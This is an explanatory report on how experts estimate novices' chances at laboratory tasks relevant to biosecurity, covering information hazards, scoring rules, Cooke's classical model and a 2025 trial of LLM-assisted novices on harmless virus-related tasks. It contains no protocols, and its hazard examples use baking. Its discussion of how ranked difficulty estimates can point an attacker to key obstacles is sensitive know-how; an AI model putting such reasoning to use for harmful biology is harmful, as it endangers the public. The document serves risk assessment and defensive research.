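# Estimating how hard biological tasks are for novices without creating a guide to harm

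## What are experts asked to estimate, and how can the answers help someone do harm?

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms and toxins. People who assess the risk of a deliberate release want to know, among other things, how many people could make such an agent. Few people are trained virologists, so the pool of possible attackers is far larger if people without training can also do the laboratory work. No statistics exist on this because nobody has counted beginners' attempts. Much of the evidence therefore comes from asking experts.

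A *difficulty elicitation* is a structured exercise in which experts estimate how likely a defined group of people is to complete a defined task. It is a form of expert elicitation, which the workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as a set of formal methods for extracting experts' judgments and combining them into probabilities with stated uncertainty. In biosecurity, the group usually consists of *novices*, people with little or no hands-on laboratory experience. The experts estimate the group's *success rate*, the share who complete the task within a stated time and with stated resources.

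An expert who explains why beginners fail at a task also reveals what a beginner would have to fix, which could help someone do harm. The limits that organisers place on these exercises are all meant to reduce that risk, but most of them also make the estimates less accurate.

### The parts of the question

The organisers have to specify who attempts the task, what training, equipment and time that person has, and what counts as success. Without these details, no answer to "How hard is this for a beginner?" could turn out right or wrong.

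A laboratory trial shows how many conditions a question to experts has to specify. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The participants were 153 adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and no instruction apart from safety training and a short course on using AI. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could repeat each task as often as they liked. Success meant reaching a measured threshold, and the staff measuring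 the samples did not know which group each came from. Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group completed the three core tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with LLMs (5.2%).

Each of these choices affects the success rate. The researchers supplied the materials, so the rate leaves out the work of obtaining them and setting up a laboratory. Participants did each task separately and never had to combine them into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues also counted people who dropped out as failures. Counting only those who kept attending raises the internet-only success rate on one task from 55.3% to 62.5%.

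The word "novice" can also cover people with very different backgrounds. Half of the participants in this trial came from biological fields of study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, set no such limit in weeks and defined novices as people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments. If an elicitation asks about "a novice" without defining the term, one expert may picture a second-year biology student and another an office worker. Their estimates will differ, though each could be correct for the person that expert had in mind.

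Once the question is fixed, organisers tend to follow a common routine. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop on cyberattacks in which experts estimated how likely a malicious actor was to succeed in creating malware with the help of an LLM of a given ability. The organisers gave everyone the same baseline, a 25% chance of success without an LLM. Each expert read the background material, entered an estimate with a short written reason, discussed it with the others and then revised it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a similar procedure in which each expert also gives a range around their best guess, the organisers word the questions tightly to avoid confusion, and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) probe the experts' reasons during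 the discussion.

Precise wording, written reasons and a combined result are meant to make experts' estimates more accurate, but they can also reveal information that would help someone do harm.

### Why risk assessors rely on estimates

The success rate matters because other estimates depend on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a particular living virus.

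In a later survey by the same institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of a large outbreak if a repeat of the laboratory trial gave various results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded at the core tasks and 1.3% if 50% did. The estimated risk therefore rose a little over fourfold when the success rate rose tenfold. A less than proportional rise makes sense because the forecasters' definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, which do not depend on novices, and because an attacker who succeeds in the laboratory still faces other obstacles. Even so, an error of several-fold in the success rate would produce a sizeable error in the estimated risk.

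Researchers cannot ethically solve this problem by running the trial on the dangerous procedure itself. A participant who succeeded would have produced the agent that the study was meant to help prevent, and would know how to do it again. Such a trial could also be illegal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, warns that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or who publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons. According to the report, this risk is greatest for studies of *uplift*, which is how much a tool such as an AI model improves people's performance over a stated baseline such as internet access.

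Researchers therefore often study harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones instead. Bengio and colleagues cite synthesising pharmaceuticals and culturing low-risk bacteria as examples. They add that governments often classify the relevant data, especially data on how states use AI, and that evaluators report their results in varying detail or withhold them entirely. Comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare and expensive. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether existing evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

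The trial by Hong and colleagues came out in the same month as that review and filled part of the gap. It is the largest public trial of its kind, but only nine participants completed the core tasks, and the models it tested, from mid-2025, are now old. It also provides no direct evidence about dangerous agents, so assessors still have to ask experts about those.

### Tacit knowledge, and why experts misjudge beginners

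Much of the disagreement about novices concerns *tacit knowledge*, the practical expertise that people usually acquire only by doing the work. A baker knows by touch when to stop kneading, and no recipe quite conveys it. In a laboratory, tacit knowledge includes a steady hand, the habit of keeping a sample free of contamination, and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy. If tacit knowledge is a large part of the work, reading or asking a chatbot will give a novice only some of what they need.

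There is some evidence for this. In the study of computer-based tasks, novices with LLMs beat the expert baseline on several benchmarks. In the physical laboratory, LLMs made no significant difference to completion of the core tasks, and the groups with and without LLMs both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. We would expect this if the missing knowledge was easier to show than to write down, but there are other possible explanations. The participants may have been poor at getting good answers out of the models, and Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not recognise a wrong answer.

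Experts' tacit knowledge is one reason to doubt their estimates of how people without it would perform. Someone who has done a procedure for years no longer notices most of the small decisions in it. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining not knowing what one knows. The beginners experts meet are also unusual, because most are students who chose the subject and have a supervisor nearby to catch mistakes early. Even an expert who judges each task sensibly may overestimate a novice's chance of completing all of them. If a novice has an even chance at each of three tasks, and the chances are independent, the chance of completing all three is only one in eight.

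All of this pushes estimates upwards, and the estimates for the trial were too high overall. Hong and colleagues had planned for a success rate of 18.8% in the internet-only group, nearly three times what they observed, and they report that the work was considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested. Among the groups that Parry and colleagues surveyed, virologists overestimated the most.

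The curse of knowledge cannot fully explain the errors in the estimates, though, because novices did much better than expected on one task. The planners had assumed it would be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. A plausible explanation is that experts who learned a skill through apprenticeship assume the apprenticeship is necessary and underestimate what a determined beginner can learn from videos and repeated attempts. If so, no simple correction, such as halving every expert's number, would make the estimates accurate.

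### How information about difficulty becomes a hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition is very broad, since almost any fact could help somebody do harm. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, reserve the term "information hazard of concern" for information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat with broad consequences.

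Bostrom distinguished several ways information can be hazardous. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a *data hazard*. A general idea can create an *idea hazard* even without details, because a capable person may work them out. An *attention hazard* arises when someone merely points to a fact that is already public. An adversary has many options and does not know which are promising, so anyone who singles out the promising ones shortens the search.

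An exercise that asks experts to estimate difficulty need not contain any data in this sense, because nobody can follow a probability like a recipe. But it can reveal where effort is worthwhile, through the wording of the question, the experts' reasons, or the compiled result. Baking is a safe example.

Suppose that a cookery school wants to know how many beginners could make good croissants at home in a weekend. Croissant dough has thin layers of dough and butter, which the baker makes by folding. If the school asks only whether a beginner could make croissants, the question reveals nothing about how to make them, but each expert will assume different conditions. So the school instead asks what share of beginners would get distinct layers if they did not chill the dough between folds. This is a much better question, but anyone who reads it learns that chilling matters, even before an expert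 answers.

Experts' reasons reveal more than their estimates. One baker, estimating a beginner's chance of success, writes: "I say 10%, because the butter melts into the dough. People blame the yeast, but the yeast is rarely the problem. With a cold work surface I would say 50%." This is a good rationale because the other bakers can see the assumption and challenge it. But a beginner could also learn from it what goes wrong, how to fix it, and what not to waste time on. The effect may be stronger where the difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, because experts are then being asked to put into words something that no book contains.

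Bridget Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the 169 participants in a large 2022 forecasting tournament normally wrote out their reasons and debated them in teams. But for the questions on catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens, the organisers asked only for numbers, in separate surveys, because they feared that discussion and written reasons might create information hazards.

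The compiled result is the least obvious of these leaks, because every item in it may already be published. Suppose the school publishes a table of the bakers' estimates for eight steps, with a success rate of 90% for seven of them and 15% for the other. If the steps are independent, a beginner has about a 7% chance of getting through all eight. Perfecting one of the easy steps raises that to only about 8%, while practising the hard step until it succeeds 60% of the time raises it to about 29%. Any cookbook lists the eight steps, but the table also shows which one most needs practice. A complaint on a baking forum might identify the same step, but it would not have the agreement of a panel of bakers behind it. From the overall figure of 7% alone, a beginner would learn little more than that croissants are hard.

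Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, make the same point by comparing a harmful project to a puzzle in which the piece of information that is hardest to find is the most hazardous to reveal. They note that this piece may be tacit knowledge of a technique. They also argue that the hazard depends on who is likely to read the information. A sophisticated group probably knows the obvious insights already or will soon find them, but many less capable people would not reach them alone. A ranked list of obstacles therefore most helps people who could not have written it, and in a difficulty elicitation those people are the novices being asked about.

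Publishing a little more information about biology can matter even though a great deal is already public, because the more material there is, the more a reader gains from having someone sort it. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026) describes how preprint servers, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, lower the barrier to knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, acknowledges that publishing it creates an attention hazard and withholds one of the prompts, even though it says the tasks cover capabilities already documented in public literature.

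The size of the added risk is a matter of judgment. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm but did not try to establish how common or serious they are. The historical cases involve general attention to a threat, which is much cruder than a table of success rates. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cite the finding that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme. The argument about compiled results rests mainly on the logic of the croissant table, which seems sound as far as it goes but cannot distinguish a trivial leak from a grave one. Secrecy also has drawbacks, so organisers cannot simply withhold everything.

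Researchers use three limits, each of which removes something that could have improved the estimate. They can replace the *target task*, the hazardous procedure whose difficulty they want to know, with a *benign proxy task*, a harmless one that calls for similar skills. They can use *coarse-graining*, which makes the question, the answer scale or the published result less specific. They can also use a *restricted panel* of experts, chosen by vetting or security clearance, who are allowed to discuss details that others may not see.

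## How can the accuracy cost of a safety limit be measured?

The accuracy cost of a safety limit is how much the limit increases the error in experts' estimates. To measure it, organisers need a scoring method and true answers to compare the estimates with. Statisticians have good scoring methods, but true answers about novices exist almost only for harmless tasks.

### Scoring an estimate

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. Suppose an expert gives a novice a probability p of completing a task, and let y be 1 if the novice succeeds and 0 if not. The two most common rules are:

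Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if y = 1, or −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. An expert who gives a novice a 20% chance of success gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a logarithmic score of 0.22 if the novice fails, or 0.64 and 1.61 if the novice succeeds.

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that experts can expect their best score only by stating the probability they believe (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Simpler rules often lack this property. If organisers used the plain distance between p and y, an expert who believed in a 10% chance of success would expect a score of 0.1 + 0.8p. This is lowest when p is zero, so the expert would do best by calling success impossible. Prizes can cause a similar problem even with a proper rule. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the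 best probabilities?* that people who are slightly behind near the end of a winner-takes-all contest have a reason to state bolder probabilities than they believe.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies that people later observe. If an expert gives each of a hundred novices a 20% chance, about 20 of them should succeed. MacKay shows how to separate calibration from the rest of the Brier score by grouping forecasts that state the same probability:

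Average Brier score = f(1 − f) − (1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − f)² + (1/N) Σ Nₖ(qₖ − fₖ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts and f is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Group k contains Nₖ forecasts with a stated probability of qₖ, and a share fₖ of the attempts in that group succeeded. The term f(1 − f) depends only on how common success was, not on the expert's forecasts. The sum containing (fₖ − f)² is the *resolution*, which is large when the expert can tell likely successes from unlikely ones. The sum containing (qₖ − fₖ)² measures miscalibration and is zero for a perfectly calibrated expert. Calibration is not enough by itself, because an expert who gave the overall success rate for every task would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing harder tasks from easier ones.

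### Why small probabilities need a different measure

The Brier score is a poor guide when success is rare. Lower scores are better, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) notes that a forecaster who always states the overall frequency gets a low score if the event is very rare or very common. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions on events that have about an even chance and 50 on events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at predicting the others gets a better score, about 0.1.

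This matters because risk assessors usually multiply the success rate by other quantities. If 1% of novices succeed and an expert says 5%, the error adds 0.0016 to the average Brier score. If 50% succeed and the expert says 54%, the error adds the same amount. But the first error makes the product five times as large as it should be, while the second makes it 8% too large.

The logarithmic score does better, adding about 0.025 in the first case and 0.003 in the second. MacKay shows that for small errors the penalty is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 25 times larger when p is 1% than when it is 50%. But a single success after a forecast of zero makes the score infinite. Both scores also depend on how common success was, so organisers cannot fairly compare an expert's scores on an easy task and a hard one.

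Organisers who know the success rate itself can measure the error in *log-odds*. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If r is the true rate, then:

Error in log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(r/(1 − r))

An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 means the expert's odds were too high by a factor of about 2.7. If an expert says 5% when the truth is 1%, the error is 1.65, which means the odds were too high by a factor of 5.2. Saying 54% when the truth is 50% is an error of 0.16. For small probabilities, the odds nearly equal the probability, so the risk estimate will be wrong by close to the same factor as the odds.

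The main weakness of this measure is that the true rate is uncertain when few people succeed. For the internet-only result in the trial by Hong and colleagues (5 successes among 76 people), the standard error of the log-odds is √(1/5 + 1/71), or 0.46, so an expert who knew the underlying rate exactly could easily appear wrong by a factor of 1.6 in the odds. If nobody had succeeded, the log-odds would have been infinite, and the analysts would have needed a workaround such as adding 0.5 to each count.

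### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

Organisers can use these measures only on questions with known answers. They therefore mix the questions they care about with *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know or will learn but the experts do not know, and score the experts on the seed questions.

The best-known way of using the scores is the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke published in 1991. For each quantity, such as the percentage of novices who will complete a task, an expert gives three values that they judge the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many seed questions, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

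The organisers count the shares s₁ to s₄ that actually fell in each interval and compare them with the expected shares p₁ to p₄. With N seed questions, the mismatch is:

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by luck. The organisers read it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions, an expert with one answer in each outer interval and four in each middle one scores 0.83, the highest score possible with that many questions (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*). An expert with three answers in each outer interval and two in each middle one scores about 0.002.

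An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score I, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to C × I, except that experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The combined estimate is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives this estimate the best score on the seeds.

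Testing experts in this way seems worthwhile because most of them do badly. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, reanalysed 45 studies and found that 75.1% of their 453 experts had a calibration score below 0.05. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

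The benefit of the weights is less clear. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of the seed questions in each of the 33 studies and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 studies on the product of calibration and information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, as equal weighting was slightly better calibrated. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that earlier comparisons judged the model by its own formula and on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Splitting the seed questions addresses only the second objection.

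The result also depends on how organisers average the estimates. If three equally weighted experts put a success rate at 1%, 5% and 30%, the average is 12%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives about 6%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that some kind of average is sensible when experts rely on much the same evidence, but that a more extreme answer than any of them gave can be justified when they have separate evidence pointing the same way. Experts estimating novices' success probably have overlapping evidence, because most of it comes from teaching students.

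Very low success rates are also hard to ask experts about. Hanea and Nane warn that experts asked about extreme percentages may give 0% as their lower value, and the true rate can't fall below that. They suggest asking experts to think in relative frequencies, such as how many people in a thousand would succeed.

### The shortage of known answers

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane therefore prefer seeds from the same subject, ideally about results that will arrive soon after the exercise. They consider seeds from a neighbouring subject less desirable, and those about past results a last resort.

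For hazardous laboratory work, the best kind of seed is almost entirely missing, so organisers have to take seeds from harmless tasks, such as those in the novice laboratory trial. These are neighbouring seeds at best, and Hanea and Nane say that researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. An expert may predict beginners' results in a teaching laboratory very well because of years spent watching students there, and that experience may be little help with a different procedure.

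A single trial with a handful of tasks also yields too few harmless results to use as seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for an exercise with up to 35 questions of interest. Several results from one trial also provide less evidence than the same number from separate trials. If the participants in a trial are unusually persistent, an expert who misjudged only their persistence will be wrong about every task. Calleo estimated that, because of such shared causes, the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social science studies provided only as much evidence as about 11 to 13 independent ones, though the numbers varied with the assumptions. In Calleo's simulations, the usual calibration score wrongly rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

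Safety limits can make this worse. Hanea and Nane recommend publishing all the questions so that others can check the exercise, but organisers who fear an information hazard may be unable to.

Risk modellers face the same shortage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that nobody can check models of catastrophic events against outcomes that have not occurred, and suggests checking parts of a model against trials of AI uplift. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common danger thresholds for AI companies from expected harm, but concluded that the evidence on biology was too limited to support a number.

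### An error budget

Although nobody can measure the total error on a hazardous task, it is possible to break it into parts and measure or guess each one. Suppose a panel answers a coarse question about a harmless proxy task, and risk assessors use the answer as an estimate for the target task. In log-odds, the total error is the sum of four parts:

- **Expert error on the proxy** is the difference between the answer that experts in general would give to a specific question about the proxy task and the true success rate on that task.
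- **Transfer error** is the difference between the true success rates on the proxy task and the target task.
- **Coarse-graining loss** is the change that coarse-graining makes to the panel's answer.
- **Panel error** is the difference between the answer of the chosen panel and the answer that experts in general would give.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that the standard deviation is 0.8 for expert error on the proxy, 1.0 for transfer error and 0.3 for coarse-graining loss, and leave panel error out for now. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

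√(0.8² + 1.0² + 0.3²) = √1.73 ≈ 1.3

An error of one standard deviation would multiply or divide the odds by 3.7. If the true success rate on the target task were 5%, the estimate would be about 16% or 1.4%. Adding panel error with a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise the factor to 4.1.

If the organisers drop the coarse-graining and ask fully specific questions, the combined standard deviation falls to √1.64, but the factor falls only from 3.7 to 3.6. They would be accepting a larger information hazard for almost no gain in accuracy. Eliminating transfer error instead, if anyone could do it, would reduce the factor to 2.3. Because independent errors are squared before they are added, the largest ones dominate the total, so a limit that adds a small independent error to an already poor estimate reduces its accuracy very little.

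The conclusion is weaker if the errors are correlated. For each pair of errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the sum under the square root increases by 2ρσ₁σ₂. The table shows the resulting factors in the odds.

| Correlation between every pair of errors | All three errors | Without coarse-graining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 6.0 |

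These errors could plausibly be positively correlated. The curse of knowledge may lead experts both to overestimate success on the harmless task and to underestimate how much harder the target task is. A vague question could add to the same error by leaving experts more room to rely on a general impression. Negatively correlated errors would partly cancel. Four kinds of error give six correlations to estimate, and there is hardly any data for estimating them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified.

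Standard deviations also leave out any error that every expert shares. If the whole panel is too optimistic by 1.0 in log-odds, adding more experts will not remove the error. Organisers could try to correct it using seed questions. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) describes a standard correction, in which the corrected log-odds equal a + b times the stated log-odds, and the analyst chooses a and b to give the best total logarithmic score on past forecasts. This needs a good archive of past forecasts, because a and b would be little better than guesses if they were based on a few seed questions from one trial.

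Only part of the transfer error is accuracy lost by using a proxy, because experts asked directly about the target task would make errors too. If the standard deviation of those errors were 1.1, a factor of 3.0, then moving to a proxy and a factor of 3.6 would be a modest loss. But 1.1 is another invented number, and it is the one whose real value nobody can obtain without known answers about the hazardous task.

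### An experiment that would measure the cost directly

Coarse-graining is the easiest limit to test. The organisers would choose harmless tasks whose success rate they know or will soon know, and write two versions of each question. In the cookery school example, the specific version might describe the recipe, the kitchen, the time allowed and the number of layers that counts as success. The coarse version might ask only how many beginners would manage to make croissants in a weekend. The organisers would randomly assign each baker one version and score both sets of answers against the share of beginners who succeeded under the conditions in the specific version, since that is the number they want to know.

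Giving every expert some questions in each version, again at random, would be more efficient because a careless expert would then affect both sets of answers equally. The accuracy lost to coarse-graining is the average squared error in log-odds on the coarse questions minus the average on the specific ones. Both versions should use the same answer scale. If the questions and the scale both became coarser, it would be unclear which change had reduced accuracy.

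Smaller losses of accuracy take more answers to detect. With the invented numbers above, the average squared error would be 0.64 on specific questions and 0.73 on coarse ones. Detecting that difference with the conventional 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 1,800 independent answers to each version, far more than a typical expert panel could give. But if coarse-graining added an error with a standard deviation of 1.0, about 50 answers to each version would be enough. Real experiments would need more, because answers from the same expert or about the same task are not independent. Even so, a moderately sized study could show whether coarse-graining does serious damage, and any loss of accuracy it missed would probably be too small to matter much. The result would still apply only to harmless tasks, and organisers would have to assume that vagueness does similar damage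 to estimates about hazardous ones.

No published study seems to have run this experiment, on laboratory tasks or any others, though the forecasting literature is large and one may exist. Several studies come close. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that seemingly unimportant changes in how a question was framed greatly changed experts' answers, but the questions were about future events, so there was no way to tell which framing gave more accurate answers. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, a registered study plan, randomly assigned forecasters to four survey conditions and asked them about experiments whose results were not yet known, which is the right basic structure for a test.

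More detail may not always improve predictions. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* found what its title says, although it studied detail in the predictions people make, not in the questions they receive. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, researchers asked doctoral students, faculty and policy practitioners to predict the results of a field trial, and told a random selection of them that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasters were far too optimistic, and being told about the pilot made no difference to their answers. If experts on novices also make little use of what organisers tell them, removing details from a question may reduce accuracy less than expected.

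## How well do experts predict novices' success at harmless lab tasks?

The best evidence comes from the novice laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, because forecasters predicted its results before anyone knew them. Of the participants who had only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks. The median expert in biosecurity or virology had forecast 20%, so the expert's odds were about 3.6 times too high. Experts made this error even though the tasks were harmless and nobody needed to replace them, describe them vaguely or restrict who saw the questions.

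### Who took part and what they had to do

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI changes what people can do in biology. Four in five participants were undergraduates. They averaged less than 5 points on a 30-point survey of laboratory experience, so most people would call them novices, but they were not typical of the public because they had volunteered for eight weeks of paid laboratory work. The 127 who took a test of nonverbal reasoning at the end averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Earlier biology experience made no detectable difference to success at cell culture, but each extra standard deviation on the reasoning test was associated with nearly double the odds of success, so a less selected group would probably have done worse.

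Three of the five tasks were core tasks, namely cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The other two were micropipetting (a warm-up in measuring very small volumes of liquid) and RNA quantification. Participants could work on several tasks at once, but some tasks opened only after success at an earlier one, and RNA quantification opened only at session 23 of 39. Each task's success rate therefore partly reflects how long participants had to work on it.

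Participants in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked AI tools on the study's laptops and network. Both groups could read discussion forums but could not post, email or message, so they could not ask outsiders for help. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only group later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

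Hong and colleagues registered the design in advance but later loosened several criteria. On the second day, they added a looser micropipetting standard that let people move on to other tasks, because few were meeting the original one. They reduced the amount of product required for molecular cloning before anyone had submitted a sample. After the laboratory work had ended, but before the analysts knew who was in which group, they lowered the threshold for virus production to allow for limits on the material they had supplied. None of these changes can have reduced the success rate, so forecasts that were too high would have looked at least as inaccurate under the original criteria.

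### What the trial found

The success rate was 6.6% with the internet only and 5.2% with AI as well, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.759). The rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

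There were weaker signs that AI helped. The AI group succeeded at cell culture more often than the internet-only group (68.8% compared with 55.3%, p = 0.059) and about six days sooner. It also had higher success rates on three of the other four tasks and got further on nearly all the intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

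The internet-only result is more useful for scoring estimates of difficulty, because it does not depend on how good the AI models were. It is still imprecise, since only five of 76 people succeeded and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 2.8% to 14.5%.

The result also depends heavily on the time limit. It took 45 days for half of the internet-only group to succeed at cell culture in the eight-week trial, so a trial of five weeks or five months might have produced quite a different success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the low success rates to the difficulty of the tasks, the short time and the participants' inexperience. An expert who judged the tasks well but misjudged the effect of the time limit would also have predicted the wrong success rate.

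Success was concentrated in a few people. In the internet-only group, about 55% completed cell culture, while 18% and 12% completed the other two core tasks. An expert who knew these rates exactly and multiplied them, as if success at each task were independent, would have predicted that about 1.2% of the group, or roughly one person, would complete all three. Five people did, more than five times the prediction. Part of the reason is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting one of the other tasks, but even allowing for that, the expected number is below two. Presumably some people were also more able or more persistent at everything.

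### The AI group as a snapshot of mid-2025

The AI result is now well over a year old, and models have improved greatly since. A member of the trial team, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. Even in 2025, participants may not have used the models they had as effectively as possible. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models.

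The models' mistakes explain some of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as completing a planning step that requires no manual skill. The notebooks indicated that only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt, and the models had often given incorrect advice. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate on the hands-on part was as high as 41% (12 of 29), not the 21% (12 of 56) that the earlier count implied.

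According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. But it suggests that better advice could change the AI group's result considerably, even if novices' manual skills stayed the same.

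No results from a repeat with 2026 models seem to be public. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the study, and MATS's *Active Site*, a project listing from a research training programme, mentions the organisation's 2026 data. The AI company Reflection is also running laboratory trials, which its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes as at an early stage. The METR essay favours running a new trial about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the essay describes a shortage of people who can run such studies as a bigger obstacle than money.

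Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the results of a repeat trial, and 65 responded. They had been told the 2025 results, and their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so their close agreement may mean only that most of them stayed near the published figure. They made these forecasts long before the reanalysis of the models' mistakes appeared. A repeat would test these forecasts and provide new seed questions.

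The internet-only result should stay relevant for longer. It also addressed novices' basic ability, which the METR essay describes as a major point of disagreement before the trial.

### What forecasters predicted

Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. The table compares their median forecasts with the results. It also includes the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial. The columns headed "odds too high by" show the forecast odds divided by the observed odds.

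| Source of estimate | Internet only | Odds too high by | With AI | Odds too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed result | 6.6% | – | 5.2% | – |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 1.2 times | 16% | 3.5 times |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 1.9 times | 27% | 6.8 times |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 3.3 times | 40.4% | 12 times |
| All 47 experts | 20% | 3.6 times | 40% | 12 times |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 6.1 times | 40% | 12 times |

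The median biosecurity expert fell between the superforecasters and the virologists.

The superforecasters' prediction for the internet-only group was almost right. The median of all 77 forecasters, 12%, was also consistent with the result, because it lies inside the confidence interval for the underlying success rate. If the true rate had been 12%, a group of 76 people would have produced five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. Chance in a single trial cannot plausibly explain why the result fell so far below the experts' prediction of 20% or the virologists' 30%.

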